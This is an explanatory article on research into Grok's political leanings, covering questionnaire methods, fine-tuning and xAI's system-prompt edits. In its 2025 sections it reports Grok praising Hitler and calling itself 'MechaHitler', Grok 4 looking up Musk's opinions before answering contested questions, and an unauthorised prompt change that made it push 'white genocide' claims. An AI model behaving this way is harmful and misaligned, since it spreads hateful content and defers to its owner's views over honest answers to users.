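# Studies of Grok's political leanings and Elon Musk's claims of neutrality

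## What Musk promised and how a chatbot's politics is measured

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which press reports from autumn 2026 call SpaceXAI. People use it in its own app and on X, the social network Musk owns. Like its rival ChatGPT, it runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue or answer text. Musk has said since 2023 that Grok should be politically neutral and seek the truth. Researchers and journalists have tested its answers ever since, often with political questionnaires written for people. How relevant their results are to Musk's promise depends on what he promised and how a questionnaire turns a chatbot's answers into a political position.

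### From TruthGPT to Grok

Musk was an early investor in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and co-chaired its board until he left in 2018. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he repeatedly posted examples that he said showed left-wing bias or censorship. On 17 February 2023 he wrote on Twitter, "What we need is TruthGPT," according to gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project*.

Two months later he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build it himself. He described a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), and he worried that OpenAI was training ChatGPT "to be politically correct". He also argued that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity. He already had a company for the purpose, X.AI Corp,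 which a Nevada business filing dates to 9 March.

Musk usually described what he disliked in ChatGPT as "woke", a label used mostly by critics for progressive views on matters such as race and gender. He used it almost as a synonym for "false". Gizmodo quotes him as saying that training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly". Business Report's *Elon Musk says his new AI will prioritise ‘maximum truth-seeking’* (2023) pointed out that he gave no detailed examples of such untruths in the Carlson interview.

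xAI launched its chatbot under a new name, Grok. *Announcing Grok* (2023), dated 3 November, promised tools "useful to people of all backgrounds and political views" and a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" most other systems reject. A month later, users on the political right complained that Grok sounded as progressive as ChatGPT, and a chart of test results by the researcher David Rozado placed it on the left. Musk replied that the chart exaggerated, but that "we are taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral", according to a Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald. He attributed the problem to the internet text on which xAI had trained the model. The company has since stated that it aims for both "political neutrality" and being "maximally truth-seeking", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

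### Where truth and neutrality part ways

The aims of truthfulness and neutrality conflict wherever the facts favour one side. In December 2023 an anti-vaccine influencer asked Grok why vaccines cause autism, and Grok replied that they do not. That answer is true but disappoints one camp, and xAI could not make it more acceptable to that camp without making it less accurate. A political questionnaire that included such an item would move a model's score away from the centre for answering correctly.

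Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a chatbot that gives opposing claims equal room can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one, a problem known as "both-sidesism". They add that the quality of the available material may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who insists on balance may have to let in misinformation.

Other questions have no factual answer. A user asked Grok in the same month whether trans women are real women, and it said "yes". People who agree on every relevant fact can still disagree about that, because the dispute is partly over what the word "women" should cover. Truth-seeking gives a developer little guidance on such questions, and neutrality gives more. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, where they ask whether people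 favour carbon taxes but not whether climate change is occurring. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) goes further and sets a separate standard for each kind of prompt: a chatbot should correct a loaded premise without overcorrecting, and should lay out a question of values without steering the reader.

If a developer accepts that division of labour, most of the conflict goes away, but a substantial disagreement remains about which questions are factual and which are about values. Musk treats value questions as factual from the start when he equates "woke" with "lie".

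### Four things "neutral" can mean

A chatbot might count as neutral if it scores at the midpoint of a political test, gives balanced arguments, treats users of different politics equally, or declines to take sides. A system can meet any one of these standards and fail the others.

The midpoint of a political test is the easiest standard of neutrality to measure, but probably the hardest to defend. Fisher and colleagues point out that moderate views between left and right are a political position too. Researchers still report distance from a test's zero, although Stray and colleagues observe that nobody has really argued that zero is neutral. The midpoint's location also depends on the test. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 questionnaires to 24 chatbots. Most of the questionnaires placed most of the chatbots left of centre, but one, the Nolan Test, placed most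 of them in the middle.

Balance of argument concerns an answer's content. Fisher and colleagues call it "reasonable pluralism", in which the chatbot presents every reasonable viewpoint, though this makes answers long and leads to disputes over what is reasonable. Stray and colleagues measure this balance on contested issues with two sides. They first exclude any answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more and the other no less. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the approval each side gives it. They had 7,434 Americans state their positions and then rate answers on 20 issues. Answers with a short paragraph for each side came out best most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average.

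Equal treatment is a property of the whole system, so it can't be judged from a single answer. Someone asking where to register to vote should get the same help in a conservative state as in a liberal one. Fisher and colleagues write this as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that the model M gives roughly the same answer to question x whether it has user information K or L. The shared answer can still lean left or right. Under the opposite policy, accommodation, the chatbot moves towards whatever the user seems to believe. Fisher and colleagues also list this as a kind of neutrality, since the developer imposes no view of its own. Such a chatbot could average out at the centre across all its users while telling each of them what they already think.

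Neutrality can mean declining to take sides. OpenAI described something close to this in early 2023, when it wrote that ChatGPT should avoid favouring any political group or taking positions on controversial topics. This is easy to achieve, and *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) warns that a response can look unbiased "simply by saying nothing substantive". *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* counts it as a failure of neutrality when a chatbot refuses to engage with a perspective the user asked for. Musk can hardly use this definition, because part of his complaint to Carlson was that OpenAI taught its chatbot to refrain from comment on sensitive questions, and xAI advertised Grok as the one that would answer.

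Fisher and colleagues conclude that complete neutrality is impossible, but they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that it comes in degrees. On that view, Musk's December 2023 phrase "closer to politically neutral" was well chosen, because it describes a change that repeated tests can check even if nobody agrees on what complete neutrality would be.

### How a questionnaire scores a chatbot

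The most common questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test uses a weighted sum of the answers to score respondents on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. *PRISM* (2024) gives the range of each axis as −10 to +10, with left and libertarian at the negative end.

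To run such a test on a chatbot, a researcher puts each statement in a prompt. Rozado's prompts had four parts: an opening phrase, the statement, the allowed answers, and a closing phrase that encouraged the model to pick one. A script chose the opening and closing phrases at random from prepared lists and started a new conversation for every statement, so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. Another language model then matched each reply to an allowed answer, and its matches agreed with Rozado's in 93% of a sample of replies. Rozado gave each chatbot each test ten times and averaged the scores.

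Averages hide a good deal. Suppose Ana and Ben each respond to four statements, scored from −2 (strongly left) through 0 (no view) to +2 (strongly right):

Ana: (−2, +2, −2, +2), average (−2 + 2 − 2 + 2) / 4 = 0

Ben: (0, 0, 0, 0), average (0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0

Both land on the midpoint, though Ana holds strong views on everything and Ben holds none. Averaging the sizes of their answers without the signs would give Ana 2 and Ben 0, but a chart of political positions normally shows only the signed average. Rozado also notes that a central score can come from opposed views that cancel out or from moderate views throughout. Answers picked at random also came out near the centre in those tests. So when a new version of a chatbot scores closer to zero, it may have become more moderate, or it may have added some strong right-wing answers that offset its strong left-wing ones. Only the individual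 answers can show which happened. Ben could not give his answers on the Political Compass Test, because it would make him pick a side on all 62 items.

The main objection to the method is this requirement to pick an option, known as forced choice. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 statements and the four options but did not insist on a choice. Every model often failed to choose, and several never chose. In a sample of these non-answers, 63% presented arguments for both sides. The researchers then added pressure in four steps, the strongest a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not pick. Some models then chose an option and others still did not. The researchers argue that a side taken only under pressure is poor evidence of a view the model would otherwise express.

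Researchers also differ on how to handle a chatbot's refusal to answer. Rozado retried up to ten times, then left the item blank or, on three tests that allow no blanks, filled in a random answer. TrackingAI, a website that follows chatbots' scores over time, may reuse a model's earlier answer for scoring, according to Lott's guide, *About TrackingAI*. Grok 4's published instructions, reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025), complicate testing because they let it ignore a required answer format on political questions and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

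The wording and format of a question also affect a model's answers. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to "state" its opinion of each statement instead of how it "perceives" it, the model's position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. When they asked for free text, such as short essays, instead of multiple-choice answers, the model switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements.

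Rozado disputes the "spinning arrow" in the title of Röttger and colleagues' paper, because scores typically varied by only about 8% between retakes and stayed left of center. The two findings are more compatible than they seem. Rozado drew a new wording for every statement, which averages out the effect of any one phrase, while Röttger and colleagues kept one wording throughout each test. Even then, both models they tested this way stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. The direction of a score is therefore more reliable than its distance from zero, and a small shift between two versions of Grok means little unless both were tested with the same prompts.

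### Two levers, and two ways in

A company can shift its chatbot's politics by fine-tuning the model or by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. Changing the prompt requires no retraining, and a new version can go live within hours. xAI did this in July 2025, instructing Grok to assume that some media information is biased (Fortune, 2025). Kröger and Barkett tested how well outsiders can detect such edits. They rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview and statistically compared the answers with those given under the original. The comparison detected the rewritten prompt in all 37 trials and produced no false positives in 13 trials without it. However, it detects only that the answers have changed, not the political direction of the change.

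Fine-tuning changes a model by training it further on selected examples. Rozado fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 snippets of left-leaning text and another on about 32,000 snippets of right-leaning text, drawn from magazines, books and machine-written answers. Each copy's test results moved to the intended side. The results of a third copy, trained on material meant to reconcile the two sides, moved towards the centre. These are modest amounts of data for a company of xAI's size, so a chatbot's maker can probably shift a persistent lean if it wants to.

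The system prompt also explains why a test may miss what the public sees. Many researchers reach a model through its API, the connection meant for developers, because they can automate it. A default API request lacks the app's hidden system prompt. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and their apps. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Adding approximate copies of the apps' system prompts only reduced the typical gap, regardless of which route scored higher, from 6.5 points to 6.4. They did not test Grok or political orientation, so their results are a reason to expect some error in a study of Grok's politics but can't be used to estimate its size.

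xAI makes the problem easier in one respect, since xAI publishes prompts for the Grok assistant and for its bot on X. The New York Times used past prompts to recreate older versions of Grok through the API, The Decoder reports. The method is a good way to isolate what a change of instructions does to a model. It is weaker as a record of what users read at the time, because the published prompts may be incomplete. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison found that a line xAI had blamed for antisemitic output appeared nowhere in the published history. Companies also update models without announcement, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes, so two tests of a chatbot under the same name may not be tests of the same model.

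## 2023 and 2024: the first versions test left of centre

xAI released Grok to paying X subscribers on Friday 8 December 2023. That same day David Rozado, who had been testing ChatGPT's politics for about a year, posted a Political Compass chart showing both chatbots. Both sat in the left-libertarian quarter, and Grok appeared to be further left than ChatGPT, according to Business Insider India's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023).

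Musk said that the chart exaggerated and promised "immediate action". He also criticised the test, calling some of its questions "outright ridiculous" and saying that many "lack any nuance". His examples included the statements that first-generation immigrants can never fully integrate into their new country, and that what is good for the most successful corporations is always, ultimately, good for everyone.

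He had a point about those two statements. They contain the words "never" and "always", so a careful person of almost any politics would disagree with them, and that disagreement is presumably scored as left-wing or libertarian. Röttger and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte gave GPT-3.5 a version of the test with the statements negated. The model scored much closer to the centre, though still left and libertarian. This suggests that phrasing can exaggerate a lean but probably doesn't create all of it. It also doesn't explain why Grok scored so close to the chatbot it was meant to differ from.

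Rozado partly agreed with Musk. He told the Washington Post that the chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests did, according to the Press Herald reprint. But he said that overall Grok's answers "tend to often be left of center", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?*. The Political Compass had already given ChatGPT a stronger lean than other tests. Fujimoto and Takemoto (2023) retested ChatGPT in *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, and it scored 30% left-wing on the Political Compass, compared with 16.9% left-wing on the Political Spectrum Quiz and 2.8% right-wing on the Political Coordinates Test.

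xAI seems to have taken the chart seriously. Rozado said that Igor Babuschkin, a researcher at the company, contacted him within minutes to ask about his methods. But it is hard to tell what the company then did. Almost two weeks after the launch, the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained that Grok was "near as woke" as ChatGPT. The Washington Post put users' contested questions to Grok that week and got the same answers as in their screenshots. Musk and X did not respond when the newspaper asked what they were doing to change Grok's politics.

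### The 24-model study

In December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado ran a larger study of 24 conversational models, including Grok. He chose most of the 11 questionnaires by their rank in Google's search results, and two for their academic background. He ran each questionnaire ten times on each model, for a total of 2,640 tests and 96,240 individual items. He varied the wording around each item, drawing on 18 opening phrases and 28 closing ones.

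A version of GPT-3.5 served as the LLM judge that matched replies to allowed answers. To check it, Rozado rated 119 replies himself and agreed with it 93% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Models gave no usable answer 11% of the time on average, but GPT-4 did so 33% of the time, often replying that it had no political preferences. Retrying solved most of these cases, and Rozado had to fill in a random answer only 105 times, too few to affect the results.

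On the Political Compass Test, the 24 models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, which is in the left-libertarian quarter. These averages are not Grok's own scores. The standard deviation on the economic axis was 1.74 points, so a model at zero would have been about 2.1 standard deviations to the right of the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, as they roughly seem to, fewer than one model in 24 should score zero or higher on that axis.

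The tests use different scales, but dividing the average distance from the midpoint by the spread between models makes their results comparable. This ratio is 2.1 for the Political Compass, 2.0 for the Political Spectrum Quiz, and about 1.1 for both the Political Coordinates Test and the World's Smallest Political Quiz. The average result is left of centre on all four. The Political Compass has the highest ratio, which fits Rozado's caution about his December chart.

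The iSideWith quizzes compare a person's answers with the positions of political parties. In the American edition, the models agreed more with the Democrats and Greens than with the Republicans and Libertarians. The models could score as libertarian on the Political Compass and still disagree with the Libertarian Party because the test's social axis concerns personal freedom. The party also wants free markets, which the economic axis counts as right-wing.

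The Nolan Test rated most models centrist. Their average on its economic axis was statistically indistinguishable from the midpoint, and they averaged 57 out of 100 on personal freedom. The World's Smallest Political Quiz also scores economic and personal freedom out of 100, but the same models averaged 33 on economic freedom and 71 on personal freedom, and mostly fell in its "progressive" region. Rozado has no explanation for the difference and says it calls for more research into whether such tests are valid. One test out of 11 doesn't overturn the pattern, but it shows that a company could truthfully advertise a left-leaning chatbot as centrist by choosing the right questionnaire.

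The study's very small p-values, such as p < 10⁻⁹ for the economic lean on the Political Compass, also warrant caution. They are valid only if the 24 models are independent, and models that learned from similar text, or from one another's output, are not. The lean is clear even without the p-values.

### Grok's own results

The study's text gives numbers only for groups of models, but its charts show Grok as a point labelled "regular mode", to distinguish it from the more sarcastic "fun mode" that xAI also offered. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*, Grok's result was also left of centre.

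*How Chatbots became Political* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a New York Times essay about the study, reports that Grok's fun mode came out as a "Democratic Mainstay", more liberal than the median model. That label is a category in the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz, one of Rozado's 11 tests.

Maxim Lott separately ran the Political Compass Test with his own prompts for his tracker. In 2023 he found every major AI economically left-wing and relatively libertarian on social questions. The National Pulse, a right-wing news site, reported that Grok was then the most economically left-wing of them. Its story is undated but mentions Bard, the name Google's chatbot had until early 2024. The site also reported that Grok's regular mode strongly agreed that making peace with the establishment is an important part of maturity, while its fun mode disagreed. Switching modes could therefore reverse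 an answer, so it matters which mode a researcher tested.

These results establish fairly well that early Grok tested left of centre, but they can't show whether Musk's promised "immediate action" had any effect. Rozado ran his study in the weeks around and after the promise, and he reports one combined result for each model rather than separate results from before and after.

### How much of the lean comes from forced choice

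When Röttger and colleagues compared the Political Compass Test to a "spinning arrow", they were criticising a whole line of research. They found 12 earlier studies that had used the test on language models, ten of which pushed the model to pick an option. One of the ten, Rozado's earlier paper on ChatGPT, added "please choose one of the following" to every prompt. None of the studies had conclusively shown that its results would hold if the prompts were reworded.

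In their own experiments, even the most compliant model, from the French company Mistral, gave a valid answer only 76% of the time when it was not pressured to. When that model and GPT-3.5 wrote free text instead, some of their answers changed sides. About two-thirds of the changes on economic statements went from left to right, and most of those on social statements went from authoritarian to libertarian.

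If Grok behaved the same way, a multiple-choice test would overstate how far left it was on economics and understate how libertarian it was. But this is quite uncertain, because the researchers did not test Grok, and their free-text prompts also demanded a clear stance.

In reply, Rozado cited a variation of 8%, measured as the standard deviation of a model's scores over ten retakes divided by their average. That figure is a median that includes the base models; the median for the conversational models alone was 6.7%. For the average economic score of −3.69, a 6.7% variation is about a quarter of a point, far less than the 1.7 points by which a reworded question moved GPT-3.5's score.

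The low variation is good evidence that the results were not random, but it says less about whether forced choice skewed them, because a biased test can also give consistent results. Rozado tested this more directly by repeating the experiment without the closing phrase that urged models to pick an answer. The share of unusable replies rose from 11% to 20%, but the conversational models' results hardly changed, so the urging probably did not produce the lean. The models still had to fit their views into the test's answer options, and this experiment can't show what they would have written in an ordinary conversation.

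Rozado concedes that the concern about predefined answers is "more valid" than the one about variability, and he recommends studying long, open-ended replies. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he again acknowledges that forced choice does not reflect how people typically use these systems.

### Explanations for the early lean

Musk blamed the internet, on which xAI had trained Grok, for being "overrun with woke nonsense". Rozado told the Washington Post that Grok and ChatGPT had probably learned from similar internet text, so their similar answers "should perhaps not be too surprising".

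One result from his study seems to count against both of them. He gave the tests to five base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as chatbots. If internet text leans left, these models should too, but they scored close to the centre, almost the same as random answers.

But base models are bad at taking tests. They gave unusable replies 42% of the time, and on the replies Rozado checked, the LLM judge agreed with him only 56% of the time. Such noise pulls scores towards the middle. A model that would score −4 with coherent answers would score about −2 if half its answers were effectively random, and errors by the judge could bring the score even closer to zero. Rozado therefore treats the result as inconclusive. He adds that a base model could have a lean from its original training that appears only after politically neutral fine-tuning makes it coherent. Musk's explanation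 therefore remains possible, but the result gives it little support.

Fine-tuning could also create the lean. Companies have people rate a chatbot's answers and then train it towards the ones the raters prefer. Lott suggested in 2023 that the raters' politics, or the rules the company gives them, could influence the chatbot's politics. Rozado warns against reading his results as evidence that companies inject their politics on purpose. A model might instead learn cautious, inoffensive answers about race or medical misinformation and then extend the attitude behind them to taxes. Mowshowitz describes a process like this, which would explain why chatbots from companies with different owners have similar leanings. Nobody outside xAI could check whether it happened with Grok, since tests of the finished chatbot can't separate the effects of different training stages.

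Another possibility is that Grok learned its politics from ChatGPT. Rozado suggests that other companies may have fine-tuned their models on text that ChatGPT wrote, although he finds it hard to believe that this explains all 24. The evidence for Grok is more direct. The Hindu reports that just after the launch, a user posted a screenshot of Grok declining a request by citing OpenAI's policy. Babuschkin replied that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had "accidentally picked up" some of it while training on web data. He also said that the problem was "very rare" and that xAI had used no OpenAI code, according to the Daily Dot.

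Some of ChatGPT's text did get into Grok through the web data that Musk blamed. The two explanations are hard to separate because by 2023 the web contained a great deal of ChatGPT's output. It is less clear whether Grok's training data included enough of it to affect Grok's politics. A model needs far less exposure to reproduce ChatGPT's refusal message than to pick up its leanings on economics, and Babuschkin was presumably referring to the visible slips when he said "very rare".

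Or xAI may not have tried to shift Grok's politics before the launch. If Musk believed that ChatGPT was "woke" because OpenAI had made it so, he might have expected a chatbot to be neutral without interference. xAI would then have fine-tuned Grok in the usual way and got the usual left-of-centre result. Mowshowitz instead treats Grok as one of several signs that attempts to steer a chatbot's politics, beyond avoiding extremes, had failed. No public record shows which explanation is right. Musk's launch-day promise to "shift" Grok is consistent with xAI not yet having made a serious attempt, and an attempt would have cost little.

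### RightWingGPT and the cost of changing a lean

The evidence on cost comes from Rozado's study, in which he fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5. He trained the right-leaning copy, RightWingGPT, on 6.8 million tokens (words and word fragments), or roughly five million English words. The text came from magazines such as National Review and The American Conservative, books by authors such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell, and right-leaning answers to political questions that GPT-3.5 itself had written. He trained LeftWingGPT on 7.6 million tokens from left-leaning sources, including The New Yorker and Joseph Stiglitz. Mowshowitz puts the total training cost at about $2,000. By comparison, xAI was trying to raise up to $1 billion when Grok launched.

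GPT-3.5 started out left of centre and RightWingGPT ended up on the right, so an existing lean is evidently no great obstacle to shifting a model's politics. However, part of the training material consisted of answers to political questions, similar to those the tests require, and a model could learn to answer such questions differently without changing how it summarises the news or writes an essay.

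We can't tell from Rozado's experiment where Grok's lean came from, because he could have pulled GPT-3.5 to the right whether its original lean came from the internet, human raters or another chatbot's text. He also used openly partisan material, so we can learn little from the result about the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning meant only to make a chatbot helpful.

The third copy, DepolarizingGPT, is more relevant to Musk's promise because it moved towards the centre. Its training used 17.1 million tokens of text, more than RightWingGPT's, mostly from a think tank's material and answers written on the same principles.

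## 2025: movement toward the centre and changes to Grok's instructions

In January 2025 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published a new ranking by Rozado of 20 chatbots, including Grok Beta. The ranking combined four measures of political lean, only one of which used questionnaires.

### The Manhattan Institute ranking

Rozado asked each model for 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, such as immigration and Medicare. He also asked for 15 short commentaries on each of 290 public figures, including senators, Supreme Court justices, journalists and foreign leaders. This gave him 810 recommendations and 4,350 commentaries per model, all in free text.

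Rozado searched these texts for 2,000 two-word phrases taken from speeches in the US Congress between 2010 and 2022. Democrats had used 1,000 of them, such as "gun violence", much more than Republicans, and the other 1,000, such as "illegal immigrants", showed the opposite pattern. Each chatbot's score was the difference between its distance from Democratic usage and its distance from Republican usage. Rozado tried the same method on a million news articles from 48 outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with the bias ratings that the website AllSides gives those outlets. However, he suspects that phrases typical of Democrats, such as "health insurance", are more common in everyday English, which would shift every chatbot's score to the left. RightWingGPT, his deliberately right-leaning model, scored as only slightly Republican.

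For two further measures, Rozado used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and each commentary as positive, neutral or negative about its subject. He treated more positive commentary on left-wing figures than on right-wing ones as a sign of bias, though some of that gap could come from which figures were on the list. The last measure was the average result on three questionnaires, including the Political Compass Test, each run ten times.

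The four measures have different scales, so Rozado converted each result to a z-score:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is a model's result on one measure, m is the average result and s is the standard deviation. He then averaged each model's four z-scores with equal weight.

Grok Beta ranked as the second least biased of 20 models, behind a small Google model, Gemma 1.1 2B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was sixth and GPT-4o seventeenth. But even the six least biased models had what Rozado calls a moderate left-leaning tilt. All 20, including Grok, used language closer to the Democrats' and gave mostly left-leaning policy recommendations. The ranking used z-scores, which compare each model with the others in the study, so a model could rank well because the rest lean further. Rozado says that a different mix of measures might have produced a different ranking.

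### Grok 3 and the question of a trend

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Musk called it "based", slang for being truthful without caring what others think. A reporter who spent a day with it found it "more mainstream than not", according to Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road*. It said that diversity programmes are not inherently racist but can become so in practice. Asked whether transgender women are women, it went through biology, identity and social constructs without choosing, whereas ChatGPT said yes, as Grok itself had in December 2023. Musk had also posted an excerpt in which Grok 3 called the news site The Information "garbage". When Axios asked about the site, Grok called it a "solid source", which is a good reason not to judge a chatbot by its owner's screenshots.

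In April, Rozado gave the newest models four questionnaires. The models still scored left of centre, but Grok 3 was closest to the centre on average. By May, Musk had shared research that put Grok nearer the centre than its rivals, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

Comparing these results with those of 2023 does not reliably show a move towards the centre, because both the model and the method changed each time. Rozado's December 2023 chart used only the Political Compass, and averaging that result with those of milder tests would place Grok closer to the centre even if Grok's answers had stayed the same.

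Comparisons within a single study are safer because they use the same measures for every model. In December 2023, Grok appeared further left than ChatGPT. In January 2025, Grok Beta ranked 15 places closer to neutral than GPT-4o and eight places closer than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Grok's position relative to OpenAI's models had therefore reversed, and the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo makes it less likely that this happened only because OpenAI's newer models had moved left. Grok probably did move toward the centre, but these studies don't show how far or whether xAI intended it.

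### Musk's complaints and xAI's edits

The evidence about causes is much better for mid-2025, because xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after two embarrassing incidents. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and the company reverted the change (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 14 May someone altered the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or taxes. xAI called this an unauthorised modification and promised to put its prompts online. Kröger and Barkett note that it never released the altered prompt.

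The next dispute was about political violence. In June, Grok told a user on X that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support, according to The Decoder. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Any training on such material would change the model itself, and the change would not be visible in a published prompt.

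Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI rewrote Grok's prompt. In the May version, it had instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. It now instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. In *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen, a programmer who studies AI, calls this change more aggressive than the earlier update. He also says that Grok had always been further right than other chatbots, but the 2023 tests contradict this. One user reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

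On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took Grok offline and removed the "politically incorrect" instruction. Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, an update it had planned before the incident. Users soon noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering a controversial question, though not before naming the best type of mango. Nothing in its official system prompt told it to, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Simon Willison's guess was that the model knew xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. The company's own account, which Willison (2025) reproduces, is similar: when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for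 what xAI or Musk had said. By 15 July xAI had added a line that told Grok to rely on its independent analysis.

Grok's political leanings are harder to measure when it looks up Musk's views. Its answers could change whenever Musk posted something new, even if xAI changed nothing, and a questionnaire would not show why.

### Replaying the old prompts

In early September 2025 the New York Times published the most detailed test of the edits' effects. Using the API, its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used, and analysed thousands of answers.

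By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to more than half of the questions to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData. That means at least 21 of the 41 answers moved right and roughly 14 moved left, a net rightward shift of perhaps seven answers or a little more. The gap between Grok's economic and social answers also widened, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

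The movement was also uneven. Grok's answers became more conservative from May onwards, but the first update after the "MechaHitler" posts moved them clearly to the left, and xAI reversed this within days. Under the 8 July prompt, Grok answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders. Three days later, after xAI had instructed it not to trust mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there are two. On 15 July, xAI went back to an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

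The Times also asked Grok the question that had annoyed Musk, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say without "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it said that data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. This doesn't strictly contradict what Grok had told the user in June, since one side could be responsible for more incidents and the other for more deaths. But Grok's answer to a partly factual question had changed after xAI revised its instructions on which sources to distrust and how willing to be to offend, without giving it any new data on violence.

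In the case that drew the most attention, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. By the next day, Grok's answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's regular themes. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) and WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) both retell the Times's account of the episode.

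Evidence could not settle whether either answer was right, because "biggest threat" depends on what one values about Western civilisation. An even-handed chatbot would have described several possible threats and who worries about them. Musk replaced one contestable opinion with another that he shared, and it's hard to see how this made Grok more neutral or more truthful.

### What a replay can and cannot show

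Metaxa and Engler (2026) stress in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that nobody can go back and ask a chatbot last year's question, so researchers who didn't record its answers at the time have usually lost them. They recommend asking the same questions every week and keeping the results. The Times had no such record, but it could replay the prompts xAI had published. As long as the model stays the same, a replay gives much stronger evidence about what caused a change in answers than any of Rozado's comparisons between versions.

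Grok's underlying model changed during the period, from Grok 3 in May to Grok 4 by 11 July. The Decoder says the Times applied old prompts to recreate older behaviour, while Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* says it compared the versions released in May and July. If the reporters used one model throughout, they isolated the effect of the instructions but did not recreate what users of the other model saw. If they paired each prompt with the model in use at the time, some of the shift could come from Grok 4's training.

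A replay leaves out any unpublished instructions, the posts Grok would have found by searching that day, and the conversation on X. A hostile thread can influence Grok's reply in the same direction.

Brookings attributes Grok's changes mostly to fine-tuning and gives the fertility answer as its example. An overnight change looks to me more like the result of an edited prompt than of retraining, and the Times showed that prompts alone could have large effects. But both explanations could be true over a longer period, and Musk's request for training material suggests that he wanted to use both methods.

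The leftward movement on social questions is harder to explain, since xAI presumably didn't intend it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that such a system is "not that easy to control" and noted that Grok still criticised Musk every day.

### Further right, but still on the left

Other tests from the second half of 2025 placed Grok left of centre. This can be consistent with the rightward movement that the Times found, although headlines sometimes presented it as a contradiction. The Times mainly measured movement between versions, while the other tests mainly measured position. A chatbot that goes from −6 to −2 on the Political Compass's economic axis, for example, has moved four points to the right but is still on the left. The Times and the other tests also used different forms of Grok.

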